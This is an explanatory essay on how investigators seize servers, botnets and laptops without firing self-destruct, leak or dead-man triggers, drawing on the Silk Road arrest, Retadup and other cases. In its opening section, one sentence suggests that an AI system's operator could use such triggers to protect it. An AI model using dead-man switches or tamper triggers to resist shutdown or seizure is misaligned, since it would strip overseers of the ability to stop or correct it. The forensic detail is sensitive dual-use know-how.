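# Seizing online systems without tripping their self-destruct or leak triggers

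## Triggers that make an online system dangerous to seize

Police seize online systems to stop crimes and find out who was behind them. These systems include drug markets, networks of hijacked computers, encrypted phone services for traffickers, and the websites of ransomware gangs, who lock victims' files, demand payment and often threaten to publish what they stole. The obvious way to seize such a system is to find the machine it runs on and unplug it.

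Some operators set up triggers, which destroy data, publish it or start an attack on somebody else when anyone interferes with the system. A self-destruct trigger erases data or makes it unreadable. A leak trigger publishes data, sends it out or releases the key to encrypted data that is already in circulation. Triggers are not limited to criminal websites, and the operator of an AI system could use them to protect it.

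### Disk encryption

The most common trigger is probably full-disk encryption, though nobody installs it as a trigger. It scrambles everything on a drive. When the user starts the machine and types the passphrase, the computer loads the key into working memory and uses it to unscramble data whenever a program reads it. Working memory needs power, so cutting the power erases the key and leaves a drive that nobody can read without the passphrase.

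*Lest We Remember*, by Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, showed that memory chips hold their contents for several seconds after losing power, even at room temperature and even when removed from the computer. That is long enough to copy usable contents, including encryption keys. This helps a team that came prepared to do it, but does little for an officer who has just switched off a computer as a precaution.

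Switching off a computer when seizing it was once standard practice. Casey, Fellows and colleagues (2011) argued in *The growing impact of full disk encryption on digital forensics* that encryption had made this unacceptable. In one of their cases, customs officers at the Canadian border saw what looked like child pornography on Sebastien Boucher's computer. Somebody turned it off before anyone had copied the files, which locked them in an encrypted volume, and prosecutors had to fight over whether they could make Boucher open it. Guessing the passphrase is an unreliable alternative. When the paper was written, neither Brazil's National Institute of Criminology nor the FBI had unlocked the drives of the banker Daniel Dantas.

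Closing a laptop's lid can be as harmful as cutting its power. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* recounts an FBI computer scientist's testimony that closing the laptop of the man who ran the drug market Silk Road would have turned it into "a brick". The effect depends on the machine, since some only go into standby. SWGDE, a working group that writes guidance for forensic examiners, warns that a computer in standby can look switched off and advises treating it as a running one.

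*The Five Basics About Live Capture* (2011), a leaflet from the RCFL, the FBI's network of regional forensic laboratories, advises officers to leave a running machine on and to pull the plug only if it is actively destroying data. SWGDE's guidance has the same exception. Neither option works well when an encrypted machine is erasing itself. Pulling the plug saves whatever is left on the drive, but that data stays encrypted and is useful only if investigators find the passphrase or a copy of the key somewhere else.

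### What sets a trigger off

One trigger is loss of power, and another is a panic command, which an operator sends after learning that something is wrong. Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, sold encrypted phones to drug traffickers. According to UNODC, the United Nations drugs and crime office, it guaranteed customers that it would delete their messages remotely if police seized a phone. The company's chief executive, Vincent Ramos, admitted that he and his partners had wiped phones in police hands, according to the Justice Department's *CEO of Encrypted Communications Company Pleads Guilty to Operating a Criminal Enterprise* (2018). EncroChat, a similar service, also gave its users a code that wiped the handset. A remote command has to reach the device, which is one reason SWGDE advises cutting a seized computer off from any network.

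A dead-man switch fires when an expected signal, called the heartbeat, fails to arrive, so cutting the system off can trigger it. A machine may send the heartbeat automatically, or a person may have to log in or press a button every so often. Because networks fail and people oversleep, the switch usually waits through a period of silence, called the grace period, before it fires.

Davis Lu, a software developer in Houston, planted code on his employer's network that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. In September 2019 the company put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop back. The code ran and affected thousands of users around the world, according to the Justice Department in *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. Lu's code checked the status of his account rather than waiting for a message, so the active account served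 as the heartbeat. The employer triggered the code with a routine personnel step, not knowing it was dangerous, and police who arrest an operator could do the same.

Tampering with a computer's hardware can also make its data inaccessible. Many computers contain a security chip that stores the disk's encryption key, checks that the machine is starting up normally and detects changes to the hardware. Casey and colleagues regarded such changes as more serious than a lost passphrase because they can make the data permanently unrecoverable, even if investigators later obtain a means of decryption that would otherwise have worked.

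Last, a person may decide to retaliate. Such a reprisal is not strictly a trigger, because no mechanism forces it to happen. The clearest example is the ransomware group BlackCat, which rented its software to affiliates who carried out the attacks. After the FBI moved against the group in December 2023, its administrator posted a message urging affiliates to attack hospitals. In a February 2024 update to its advisory *#StopRansomware* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that health care had been the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims whose data the group had leaked since mid-December, and judged that the administrator's post was the likely reason. Investigators can sometimes work out in advance what an automatic trigger will do, but they can only guess how a person will react, since that person may be bluffing or may go further than threatened.

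### What a trigger does

A team that knows what sets off a trigger knows what to avoid. How bad a mistake would be depends on the trigger's effect, mainly on whether anyone can undo it.

Locking is the mildest effect, because anyone who finds the key can reverse it. The investigators who searched the premises of Max Ray Butler, a dealer in stolen payment cards, expected encryption and planned the search to reach the machines while they were running. They recovered enough cryptographic data to open Butler's drives afterwards. Erasure is permanent unless another copy exists. A leak is also permanent, and it is worse because it harms the people whose data it was, and later success against the operators cannot get the data back.

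Two further effects, attacking and moving elsewhere, depend on how the system is built. A botnet is a network of computers and other devices that criminals have infected and can control remotely, mostly without the owners noticing. Each infected device, or bot, receives commands from a command-and-control server. A few servers can control millions of bots. In June 2026 the Dutch cybersecurity centre, NCSC (2026), announced action against 200 servers that had controlled at least 17 million devices.

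Seizing a botnet's servers leaves its bots infected, and they accept commands from whoever next manages to reach them. The operator can therefore still use them to attack, as Dutch police found in 2010 when they moved against the Bredolab botnet. After several failed attempts to regain control, the suspect used 220,000 infected computers to flood LeaseWeb, the hosting company whose servers the police were taking, with traffic. Prince (2010), in *Bredolab Botnet Suspect Busted in Takedown*, reported that the flood stopped only when three more servers, in Paris, went offline. This attack was a reprisal, but an operator could in principle automate such an attack.

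Leftover bots also let a botnet's operators move to new servers. In November 2008 McColo, a US company that hosted the command servers of several large botnets, lost its internet connections, and spam levels dropped steeply. The Register (2008) reported that new servers for one of the botnets, Srizbi, then appeared in Estonia, and that some 100,000 bots could connect to them for about 13 hours. Nobody knows how many did, since many of the computers were probably switched off. After the Estonian servers went down, one in Frankfurt was still sending commands.

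Websites can move too, and those on Tor, a network that hides the location of its users and servers, can do so without changing their address. The address of a Tor site, called an onion service, is a public key. The operator uses the matching private key to sign the notice that directs visitors to the site. A visitor's software checks the signature against the address, so only the holder of the private key can run the site, as the Tor Project explains.

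Police who obtain the site's private key can answer at its address from their own machine. Cutting power to an encrypted server may make the key inaccessible, along with everything else on the server. An operator who kept a copy of the key can reopen the site from another machine even after police seize the original. Tor's designers have also described a way to keep the main key off the server, so that somebody who captured the server could impersonate the site only for a limited time. The Tor Project's *Protocol overview* notes that the software did not yet support this as of an early test version.

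### Three aims that pull against each other

A team seizing an online system aims to stop the harm, keep the evidence, and prevent the release of data that would hurt people. It can often do all three. When it can't, it has to decide which one to compromise on, preferably before anyone touches a machine.

Stopping harm to victims can conflict with protecting an investigation. In the summer of 2021, ransomware reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses through Kaseya, a Florida software company. The FBI reportedly had a key that could have unlocked the victims' files but held it back for nearly three weeks while it planned an operation against the hackers. The FBI was protecting that operation more than evidence, but the conflict is the same, because releasing the key would have alerted the hackers that someone had access to their systems. The House Oversight Committee (2021) demanded an explanation,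 pointing out that schools and hospitals were among the victims. Bryan Vorndran, the head of the FBI's cyber division, defended the choice before the committee by comparing it to accepting some discomfort for a sick relative in order to cure the disease completely, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. His argument is fair in general, but in this case the hackers disappeared before the FBI could act, so the delay hurt the victims and the planned operation never took place.

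Trying to stop the harm can also trigger a leak. The ransomware group Ragnar Locker warned victims that if they went to the police, or even hired a negotiator, it would treat this as "a hostile intent" and publish all their data at once, according to Dark Reading's *Ragnar Locker threatens to leak data if victims contact authorities*. A victim who reports an attack helps police stop the next one but puts its own files at risk. Police still pursued the group, making two arrests in Ukraine in October 2021 and taking it down two years later, according to *Ragnar Locker ransomware gang taken down by international police swoop* (2023).

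Deleting stolen data to prevent its release can also destroy evidence. Australia's signals intelligence agency said in 2025 that it had deleted roughly 250 terabytes of stolen data over the previous year while working against hosting companies that cater to criminals, according to ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement* (2025). Deletion keeps that copy from being sold or published, but a prosecutor might want the files to show who the victims were and what the thieves took. This conflict is inferred from what deletion does; nobody involved has complained on record, and the agency may well have made copies first. Deletion also protects only data that the thieves haven't copied elsewhere, which is hard to establish from outside.

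### The race

In every seizure, the team must get from its first detectable move to full control before the target notices and reacts. If the team needs time *c* to take control, and the target needs *n* to notice and *r* to react, the team succeeds when *c* < *n* + *r*.

The time a team has before the target reacts varies widely. Somebody sitting at an open laptop may need only a second or two. An automatic tamper check reacts almost instantly, faster than any team can act, so the only safe course is to avoid setting it off. A group spread over several countries may need hours. The HIPAA Journal reported that a BlackCat spokesperson announced the group had "unseized" its websites within hours of hearing US officials announce the operation.

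Control also has to be lasting and complete. McColo briefly got back online through a Swedish network provider in mid-November 2008, and the provider soon dropped it after security researchers complained. According to eWeek, that was still enough time for the operators of another botnet, Rustock, to send an update to their bots. When the Dutch police took 143 Bredolab servers, Martin (2010), in *Anti-botnet operations*, called the result a partial success because a couple of command nodes were still active afterwards.

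A dead-man switch can trigger without the target noticing anything, so *n* + *r* becomes whatever remains of the switch's grace period. That period starts when the heartbeat stops, which may be when police arrest the person sending it. If the last signal went out some time before the arrest, part of the period has already passed.

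## Mapping the triggers and choosing how to move

Preparation leaves a team less to do once the target might notice, because the slowest work is already done. The team finds every server, obtains copies of their contents without alerting the operator, reads the code for triggers, lists everyone and everything that expects a signal, and secures legal authority in each country involved. These steps overlap because a copy of one server often reveals others, and police usually need a court order before anyone will make them a copy.

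### Finding and copying the servers

Silk Road is an unusually well-documented example because lawyers for its operator, Ross Ulbricht, challenged the search and the FBI had to explain it in court. In *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (2014), the lead agent gave the FBI's account under penalty of perjury. The FBI traced the site to a data centre in Iceland in early June 2013. On 12 June, US prosecutors asked the Reykjavik police to find out who rented the server, collect records of its traffic and covertly copy its contents.

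The Reykjavik police left the riskiest step, copying the server, until last. They first looked up the customer and recorded traffic, neither of which disturbs the machine. The heavy Tor traffic suggested that they had the right server. They then got an Icelandic court order and made the copy on 23 July. The FBI received it about six days later, and the market kept running until October.

The copy contained sales records, private messages and the site's own code. In the code the FBI found the address of a backup server it hadn't known about, and a search of that server in September revealed a second backup. If police had simply raided the Icelandic data centre in July, they would have left Ulbricht two backups to rebuild the market from.

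If Ulbricht had been alarmed, investigators would probably have lost the original too. A log on his laptop, which Tarbell quoted, records that he moved to a new server in March 2013 after deciding somebody had found the old one's address. In May, after another leak, he wrote that he "had to redeploy/shred" a server. Slow paperwork could have the same result. In February the FBI had asked Iceland about a different server in the same data centre, and by the time the traffic records arrived in May, that machine no longer hosted a website.

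The sworn date of the copy is 23 July, but there may have been an earlier one. Ulbricht's lawyer Horowitz noted in *Declaration of Joshua J. Horowitz* (2014) that several of the copied files were dated before 23 July and that the government itself dated its earliest image to 6 June. The blog emptywheel, in *A Remarkable Date for the Virgin Birth of the Silk Road Investigation*, noted that one of the four archives in the first batch of evidence fits the July date, while the other three are dated 6 June. The location is not in doubt, since the Icelandic police confirmed in their *Statement from Reykjavik Metropolitan Police regarding Silk Road* (2013) that the site ran in Iceland and that they had been helping since mid-May.

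Horowitz also challenged the FBI's explanation of how it found the server. Tarbell said that the site's login page had leaked the server's real address. Horowitz replied that the server's settings would have refused any visitor except the machine that displayed the site to users. He added that the FBI's only surviving record, 19 lines of the server's log, showed agents reaching a database tool rather than the market. Horowitz was arguing for a client, but the lack of records is a weakness. Investigators who expect to explain a covert search in court should log every step.

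It is less clear how the police copied a busy server without Ulbricht noticing. According to WIRED's *The Untold Story of Silk Road Part 2*, the server had a mirror drive, a second disk with the same contents, which the police pulled out and handed to Tarbell in Reykjavik. That doesn't fit well with the declaration, in which the FBI's only part in the copying was to consult on its timing. Still, a mirror drive would explain how the police copied the server without shutting it down.

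In every version, the copy depends on someone with physical control of the machine. Often two companies have access. The Icelandic data centre had leased the server to a foreign web-hosting firm, which leased it to Ulbricht, and either company could have warned him. For the first backup server, the FBI served warrants on both the data centre and the reseller and got essentially the same contents from each, so in hindsight one warrant would have been enough. Even when the host cooperates, the copying can alarm the operators, as it did when Dutch police investigated the drug market Hansa.

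### Reading the copy

*Putting an end to Retadup*, by the antivirus company Avast, explains that researchers can take apart the malicious program on a victim's computer, but can usually only guess at what the server does until they have a copy of its code. Avast took part in the Retadup operation described below.

One sensible way to read that code is to look for anything that erases data, sends it out or launches an attack, and then work backwards to whatever triggers it. In Davis Lu's program, for instance, this search would have found a command to lock out every user, and the line above it would have shown that the command depended on his account.

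If the copied disk is encrypted, the team also needs the key, perhaps from a copy of the running machine's memory. A copy also goes out of date, so the Reykjavik police copied the Silk Road server again when they seized it, to capture any changes since July. For the same reason, Avast built a tracker that raised an alert whenever Retadup's authors released a new version or sent their victims something new.

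A more serious limit is that the trigger may be somewhere else. A dead-man switch meant to survive a seizure has to run on a machine that the police don't take, or depend on a person they don't arrest. The copied server may show that a message goes out every hour but not what happens when the messages stop. A team that can't find the receiving end has to assume that stopping the messages is dangerous and plan to keep sending them. Neither Avast nor Tarbell reported finding an automatic trigger, so these two cases don't show how well code reading works against one.

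The list of expected signals should therefore cover people as well as machines, and record how often each normally receives a signal and what it does if none arrives. Retadup's infected computers contacted the server regularly, and the server told them to wait unless there was a new command. People are less regular. In September 2013, the FBI compared the times Ulbricht was online with the activity of "Dread Pirate Roberts", Silk Road's operator, to confirm his identity. The same kind of record shows how long a suspect is normally away, and so how long a silence his partners are likely to ignore.

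### Authority in each country

When servers stand in several countries, the date of a seizure may depend on the slowest legal system. The FBI had no power to direct the Reykjavik police, who decided for themselves whether copying the server was lawful and when to do it. For the final seizure, the Americans sent a new request on 26 September 2013, five days before Ulbricht's arrest, asking Iceland to take the server at a time to be agreed with the FBI. Getting permission first and agreeing on the time later is a good arrangement for any cross-border operation. If one country's approval is still missing when the others move, the operator is warned and still has a working server there.

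Police also use this kind of quiet cooperation against targets whose criminality is more contested. In October 2026 Amsterdam police took a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, a dissolved network that had provided online services to left-wing groups. The US says these included Antifa, which the Trump administration has designated a terrorist organisation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government*, reported that the police made no announcement and that an image of the server would go "straight to America". A full copy includes the data of everyone who used the server, so a judge has good reason to ask whether a narrower copy would be enough.

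### Four ways to move

Once a team knows the triggers, it can choose how to take the system. Unplugging means cutting a machine's power or its connection. Live capture means seizing a device while it is switched on, unlocked and logged in. In a covert takeover, the authorities secretly run the seized service as if its operators were still in charge. A substitute server is the authorities' own machine, which answers in place of the seized one.

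| Way to move | What it avoids | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugging | Panic commands, which can no longer reach the machine | Disk encryption, dead-man switches, and reprisal once the operator notices the outage |
| Live capture | Disk encryption on the captured device, and panic commands from the person arrested | Dead-man switches that need that person, and panic commands from partners |
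| Covert takeover | Disk encryption, dead-man switches and reprisal, while nobody notices | Any of these, if somebody notices during the changeover or later |
| Substitute server | Dead-man switches in the devices that call the server, and their search for a new one | Disk encryption on the original server, and reprisal through any server the team missed |

A recent copy of the server's contents makes unplugging, which looks worst in the table, a much better option. If the disk locks, the team loses only the changes made since the copy. The copy does not stop a leak trigger, though.

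Covert takeover avoids the most triggers, but it has a drawback that the table doesn't show. The police have to keep a harmful service running, and they become partly responsible for what it does. A substitute server can stop the harm immediately, as one did with the Coreflood botnet in 2011, but only if the team can produce responses that the devices contacting it accept. If those devices check for the operator's digital signature, the team needs the operator's key.

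Teams also combine the four. The FBI arrested Ulbricht in San Francisco on 1 October 2013, and the site went down the next day.

### Retadup

The 2019 Retadup operation succeeded by using a covert copy, a substitute server and ordinary takedowns. Retadup was a worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, and it had infected hundreds of thousands of Windows machines, mostly in Latin America. Its operators mainly used them to earn money by mining cryptocurrency.

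Avast began watching the Retadup worm closely in March 2019 and found a flaw in how infected computers communicated with their command server. Whoever controlled that server could send a particular reply that made the worm remove itself. Clean-ups of this kind often use the worm's own channel to run a removal program on each victim's computer, but the flaw made that unnecessary. This presumably made legal approval easier, since the French authorities would only be answering requests from computers in other countries, without running any new software on them.

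Most of the command servers were in France, so at the end of March Avast took its plan to the National Gendarmerie, one of the country's police forces. While the Gendarmerie presented the plan to a prosecutor, Avast tested the clean-up on its own machines. The Gendarmerie also got a snapshot of the command server's disk from the hosting company and gave Avast the parts that held no private information about victims.

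The snapshot showed eleven versions of the command software on one server, each controlling its own variant of the worm. Anyone planning a substitute server needed to know this, because computers whose variant got no usable answer would have stayed infected. The snapshot also suggested that the worm's authors were careless. They had accidentally infected their own server with another virus, Neshta, and had done nothing to hinder outside analysis.

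Avast's main fear during these months was that the worm's authors would notice the operation. Mining gave them a steady income, which was a reason to keep quiet. But if they learned that they were about to lose the whole network, they might push ransomware to hundreds of thousands of computers to make a final profit. They were capable of this, since the worm had already installed ransomware in some cases. Avast and the Gendarmerie had to be especially careful while copying the disk and building the tracker, when the authors might have spotted them.

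In July the prosecutor approved the plan, and the Gendarmerie replaced the command server with one whose reply made the malware remove itself. Several thousand infected computers contacted it in the first second. The FBI took down the part of the network in the United States after the Gendarmerie alerted the bureau. By 8 July the malware's authors had lost control completely. The approval came in July, so they had at most about a week to use any remaining servers, and Avast reported no reprisal. By the time Avast published its account, the substitute server had cleaned more than 850,000 machines. Peru had the most, according to SecurityWeek's *Avast, French Police Remove Retadup Malware From 850,000 PCs*.

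Dark Reading's *AV Vendor & French Gendarmerie Take Down a Transnational Worm* is partly right to attribute the success to luck, because it depended on a flaw in the malware, but the host's cooperation mattered more. Without the flaw, the French could still have considered sending a removal program, though that would have been legally harder. The host gave them the disk without tipping off its customer, and nothing in the worm's code could have made up for a refusal.

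### When the host refuses

A "bulletproof" host rents out servers on the promise that it will ignore complaints and police requests. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), one such host, Virtualine, advertised an "additional protection plan" in March 2026. When an official request arrived, Virtualine would move the customer's server to an unrelated shell company and switch it back on there. For a customer on this plan, the legal request that produced the Retadup snapshot would have triggered the move.

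On 27 October 2026 US authorities announced that they had seized Virtualine's domain, virtualine.net. A domain is a name that directs visitors to a server, and a central registry keeps the record of who controls it. Police with a court order can go to the registry without involving the host. American Banker's *Feds seize website used in massive crypto scheme* describes another recent case, in which the registry Verisign appears to have cooperated fully.

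But changing the domain record doesn't affect the servers behind it. They stay on with their data, the operators keep whatever access they had, and customers' own sites still work under their own names. The US Department of Justice acknowledged in its announcement that Virtualine was still hosting a site where criminals sold sexual images of children. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports the research firm TRM Labs' general point that seizing a domain makes a service harder to find and use, but doesn't establish that the operator has stopped or that customers have lost their servers. The Justice Department also didn't name any operators or announce charges, according to Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*.

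The operation may have gone beyond the domain. On the same day, Dutch police took about 50 servers of an unnamed bulletproof host from a data centre in Limburg and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*, wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a link to Virtualine, but there probably is one. Markovic (2026), in *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider*, listed the Midden-Nederland police among the FBI's partners, and Drimble's *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster* (2026) reported that this force's cybercrime team took the Limburg servers. The FBI and German police also took part in the Dutch investigation, according to Nieuws.nl's *Politie neemt servers in beslag bij internationaal onderzoek* (2026).

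The Limburg servers stood next to legal ones, which suggests a way around an uncooperative host. Such a host often rents its space from an ordinary company that answers to the courts. Police can go to that company, although they may have to settle for seizing the machines if they can't arrange a quiet copy. They can also combine a domain seizure with work on the servers. Phillips (2026) reported in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* that in November 2026 US authorities seized domains used to spread Gootloader, malware that had led to ransomware attacks, and removed it from more than 100 servers.

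Seizing the servers doesn't end the business for good. Martin cited a report by the security firm Intel 471 that earlier crackdowns had driven customers to newer hosts, run by former resellers of the old ones.

### Whether to wait

Mapping the triggers takes time, during which the service keeps hurting people and the operator may find out. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off.

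Suppose that acting now has a 40% chance of firing a trigger that would do 100 units of harm. Mapping the system first would lower that chance to 10%. Meanwhile the service does 1 unit of harm a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that the operator discovers the investigation, which fires the trigger. Acting now has an expected cost of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If mapping takes *t* days, the expected cost of waiting is

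*t* + 100 × (1 − 0.99^*t*) + 10 × 0.99^*t*

The first term is the harm the service does, the second is the damage caused by being discovered, and the third is the risk that remains when the team moves.

| Time spent mapping | Harm from the service | Cost of discovery | Remaining risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (act now) | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 14 days | 14 | 13.1 | 8.7 | about 36 |
| 21 days | 21 | 19.0 | 8.1 | about 48 |

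Mapping removes 30 units of risk, but each day spent on it adds a little under 2, so waiting is worthwhile if the work takes 16 days or less. The calculation counts harm for the full period even if the operator discovers the team early and the service stops, but over 14 days this overstates the total by less than 1 unit.

The advantage of waiting 14 days depends on small differences in the estimates. If the daily chance of discovery were 2%, the total would rise to about 46, and the team should have acted at once. Acting at once becomes the better choice at roughly 1.4%, and no investigator can tell 1% from 1.4%. It is also the better choice if mapping lowers the risk only to 15%.

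Investigators can often estimate the daily harm, for example by counting victims. They rarely know the chance of discovery, because operators don't tell them when they become suspicious. Before reading the code, investigators may not even know whether a trigger exists, so the 40% is a guess, and the 10% is a guess about how much they will learn. The harm from a leak depends on who gets the data and what they do with it. Investigators also only partly control how long they wait. Icelandic authorities took 41 days from the June request to copy the Silk Road server, and the Retadup case took about three months from Avast's first contact with the Gendarmerie to the prosecutor's approval.

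With the invented numbers, both waits would have been far too long. Retadup's was easier to justify because mining cryptocurrency did much less harm per day than a wave of ransomware. But even if the mining had done no harm and the other numbers were unchanged, a 90-day wait would beat acting at once only if the daily chance of discovery stayed below about 0.45%.

The risk also varies from day to day. Watching traffic from outside may add almost none, while copying a disk may concentrate most of it in one hour. A team can therefore do the passive work first, as the Reykjavik police did, and copy the disk only once it knows it has the right machine.

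## Arresting the operator while the machine is unlocked

The FBI learned from its copy of Silk Road's server how the market worked, but not who was typing as Dread Pirate Roberts. Agents hoped to find that out from Ross Ulbricht's laptop. They expected it to be encrypted, so they had to arrest him while he was logged in to it and seize it before he could close the lid.

Prosecutors described a file on Ulbricht's laptop, named "emergency", that listed what to do if police were closing in. According to Krebs on Security (2013), the list began with encrypting important files and copying them to a memory stick, then destroying the laptop's hard drive. Those steps needed some warning and probably several minutes, whereas closing the lid would have locked the same data in a second.

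### Eight minutes in the library

The FBI first planned to arrest Ulbricht at his home in San Francisco on 2 October 2013. Thomas Kiernan, an FBI computer scientist who took part, testified at the trial that the agents moved a day early because they saw an opportunity to arrest Ulbricht with his laptop on (transcript by Southern District Reporters). Business Insider reported that agents following him had noticed he sometimes worked in a nearby library.

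The public setting mattered. Kiernan agreed under cross-examination the next day that Ulbricht would have had time to close the laptop if agents had come through the apartment door (*United States of America v. Ross William Ulbricht*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2015, transcript of the trial's sixth day).

The FBI also had someone inside Silk Road. In late July, Jared Der-Yeghiayan, a Department of Homeland Security agent, had taken over the account of a moderator called Cirrus. He worked ten to twelve hours a day on the market and its forums and was paid about $1,000 a week in bitcoin, according to *Undercover Agent Reveals How He Helped the FBI*. The job gave him access to the staff chat, where he could see whether the operator's account, "dread", was online.

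On 1 October "dread" went offline at 2:47 pm, and Der-Yeghiayan warned the FBI that Ulbricht was probably leaving home. Der-Yeghiayan and Kiernan then watched Ulbricht walk up the street with a small shoulder bag. Ulbricht went into a café where he had worked the day before, found it crowded, left after about thirty seconds and walked to the public library. At 3:08 pm "dread" came back online.

Der-Yeghiayan, writing as Cirrus, asked Ulbricht, who was using the name "dread", to check a flagged message. To do that, Ulbricht had to log in to a staff-only part of the market. Seizing the laptop while it was open would have been enough to defeat the encryption, but the agents also wanted to catch him running the site.

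Before agreeing, "dread" asked whether Cirrus had exchanged bitcoin before taking the job. The question may have been small talk or a test, but an agent who hadn't learned the account's history could have given himself away. Der-Yeghiayan answered that he had, but only briefly, and that he had stopped because of reporting requirements. When "dread" asked which post he meant, Der-Yeghiayan knew that "dread" was on the right page and told the FBI's lead agent, Christopher Tarbell, to make the arrest.

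Tarbell had already emailed the team to allow time for the chat, then take the laptop, and then arrest Ulbricht. Officers usually want to control the person first. Taking the machine first leaves the suspect unrestrained for a few seconds, which is reasonable only if nobody expects a weapon.

Inside the library, a few agents quickly discussed how to make Ulbricht turn away from the screen. Two of them, a man and a woman, walked up behind him and started shouting at each other like a quarrelling couple. When Ulbricht turned to look, the man pulled the laptop aside. As Ulbricht started to get up, the woman took it. Kiernan, who had been waiting about 20 feet away, then took it from her. His first photograph of the screen is timed at 3:15:56, just under eight minutes after "dread" came online.

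The quarrel lengthened *n*, the time before the target notices, because at first it seemed to have nothing to do with Ulbricht. By the time he understood it, the laptop was out of reach. The testimony suggests that the agents improvised a good deal, although *Undercover Agent Reveals How He Helped the FBI* describes them as having left nothing to chance. They had changed the day, Ulbricht had chosen the building, and they worked out the diversion when he was already sitting there. They had prepared the undercover account, the search warrant for the laptop and the people who would handle it.

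The accounts differ on where Der-Yeghiayan was during the chat. Kiernan left him on a bench across the street with his laptop open, but Der-Yeghiayan said he walked over and sent his messages from a stairwell in the library. A Courthouse News report on the closing arguments says he was writing from a café. He may have moved. The accounts differ more seriously on when Kiernan first photographed the screen. Another Courthouse News report says he did so during the chat, before the diversion, but Kiernan testified that he took his first photograph right after he got the laptop. His version is more likely, since he had been standing 20 feet away behind a case of books or magazines.

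Ulbricht's lawyer, Joshua Dratel, also disputed where his client had been sitting. Kiernan placed Ulbricht at a table against the window, but Dratel argued that a seat there would have left no room for a quarrel behind him. Kiernan had twice told prosecutors that Ulbricht had his back to him and was looking out of the window. The dispute has little bearing on what was on the laptop, but it shows how soon a witness's memory of a fast arrest becomes unreliable. Filming the table from the start would have settled where Ulbricht sat.

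Dratel then read out a message that Dread Pirate Roberts had sent to a worried employee in January 2013, eight months before Ulbricht's arrest. Roberts wrote that, realistically, police could prove something only by watching the employee log in and work, and that somebody could stand behind a person without being noticed. Dratel meant to suggest that a man who knew this would not have sat with his back to a public room, as Ulbricht had. The judge didn't allow the question.

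### Keeping the laptop awake

Before touching anything, Kiernan photographed the screen with the chat with Cirrus still open. He then looked for anything that might lock the machine, such as a screen saver or a program that would put it to sleep. Closing the lid, logging out or losing power would also have locked it. He opened a terminal (a window for typing commands), listed the running programs and confirmed that the disk was encrypted.

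The browser was showing Silk Road's support page, so Kiernan pressed the back button to see where the user had been. He came to a page called "mastermind", which listed 144,336 bitcoins as "cold BTC", and then to a landing page that named the user as Dread Pirate Roberts. Each click changes something on the machine and may send a request to the live site. Clicking through pages is still worth doing when the information would disappear with the session, provided the examiner photographs each page, as Kiernan did with his phone. Kiernan also plugged in a new USB drive and started copying documents.

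He first testified that he had worked on the laptop in the library for about three hours. Later the same day, he said he had spent about an hour there and the rest of the time in a car and at Ulbricht's home, where he waited for a forensic examiner. In the car, his only job was to keep the laptop on.

| When | What happened to the laptop |
|---|---|
| 1 October, about 3:15 pm | Agents take it from Ulbricht |
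| 3:15:56 pm | Kiernan takes the first photograph |
| About 4:15 pm | Kiernan carries it to a car and on to Ulbricht's home |
| About 5:30 pm | The forensic examiner arrives |
| 7:42 pm | First attempt at a complete copy fails, and the examiner tries again |
| 3 October | The examiner computes the copy's fingerprint and starts copying the memory |

Someone moving a running laptop can drop it, close it by habit or let the battery run out. The agents could have summoned the examiner to the library instead, but then they would have had to guard an open laptop in a public room for more than two hours. A team that expects to move a machine should bring a charger that fits and decide beforehand who will carry the machine.

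### Copying it, and the crash

The examiner was Christopher Beeson, an FBI special agent at the Silicon Valley branch of the RCFL. He testified that he normally powers a computer down, removes the hard drive and copies it, so that the data can't change while he works. The RCFL's leaflet advises officers to leave a running machine on. His practice is compatible with that advice if officers leave the decision to the examiner and the examiner checks for encryption before switching anything off. Here Kiernan had already checked, so Beeson had to copy the laptop while it was running.

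Beeson didn't know how long he would have access, so he began with the files most likely to be useful. He packed the user's home folder into a single archive, then did the same with several other folders. One of these runs ended with an error because a file had changed while the program was reading it. He couldn't tell which file it was, and at that point he wasn't sure he had copied everything.

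The session was still open, so he went on to make a complete copy of the laptop's Linux half. The laptop could also start in Windows, but live capture can only get data the owner has already unlocked, and only the Linux half was running and unlocked.

Beeson wanted to compute a fingerprint, or hash, at the same time. This is a short string calculated from the data, and changing even one full stop in a file produces a completely different string. The combined command failed with a permission error at 7:42 pm. He ran it again without the fingerprint, which he didn't compute until 3 October. The fingerprint can show that nobody altered the copy after that date, but the court had to rely on Beeson's word and notes for the two days before.

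Investigators also can't check a copy of a running machine by making a second one. Beeson told the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York that a second copy would never have matched the first, because parts of the file system changed every time he typed something.

Then the laptop crashed, which locked it. Courthouse News reported Beeson's admission that the crash happened during imaging. *Mishandling of Critical Evidence*, a page from the campaign to free Ulbricht, adds that Beeson crashed the computer while trying to copy its memory two days after the arrest, when he already had the copy of the disk. He had been unsure how to copy the memory and had needed to ask for help and look up instructions.

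The campaign page is partisan, and it wrongly calls Beeson's laboratory a private contractor. But it cites the transcript page by page, and its timing fits Beeson's earlier testimony that he started on the memory on 3 October. The page doesn't contradict Courthouse News, since copying memory is also imaging. The FBI therefore lost whatever was in memory when the laptop crashed, but still had the disk copy. If Beeson had started with the memory and crashed the laptop on the first evening, the FBI would have had only Kiernan's photographs and the files on his USB drive.

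### The backup drive

Agents searching Ulbricht's home found two USB drives. The larger one held two encrypted files from late September 2013, which Kiernan opened with a password he had found on the laptop. One contained files for the Silk Road website, and the other contained older versions of a backup folder on the laptop.

The live capture therefore also gave investigators access to the backup, because the USB drive would have been unreadable without the laptop. Ulbricht may have made the backup as part of his emergency plan, or at least out of the same habit, since the plan's first step was to put an encrypted backup on a memory stick.

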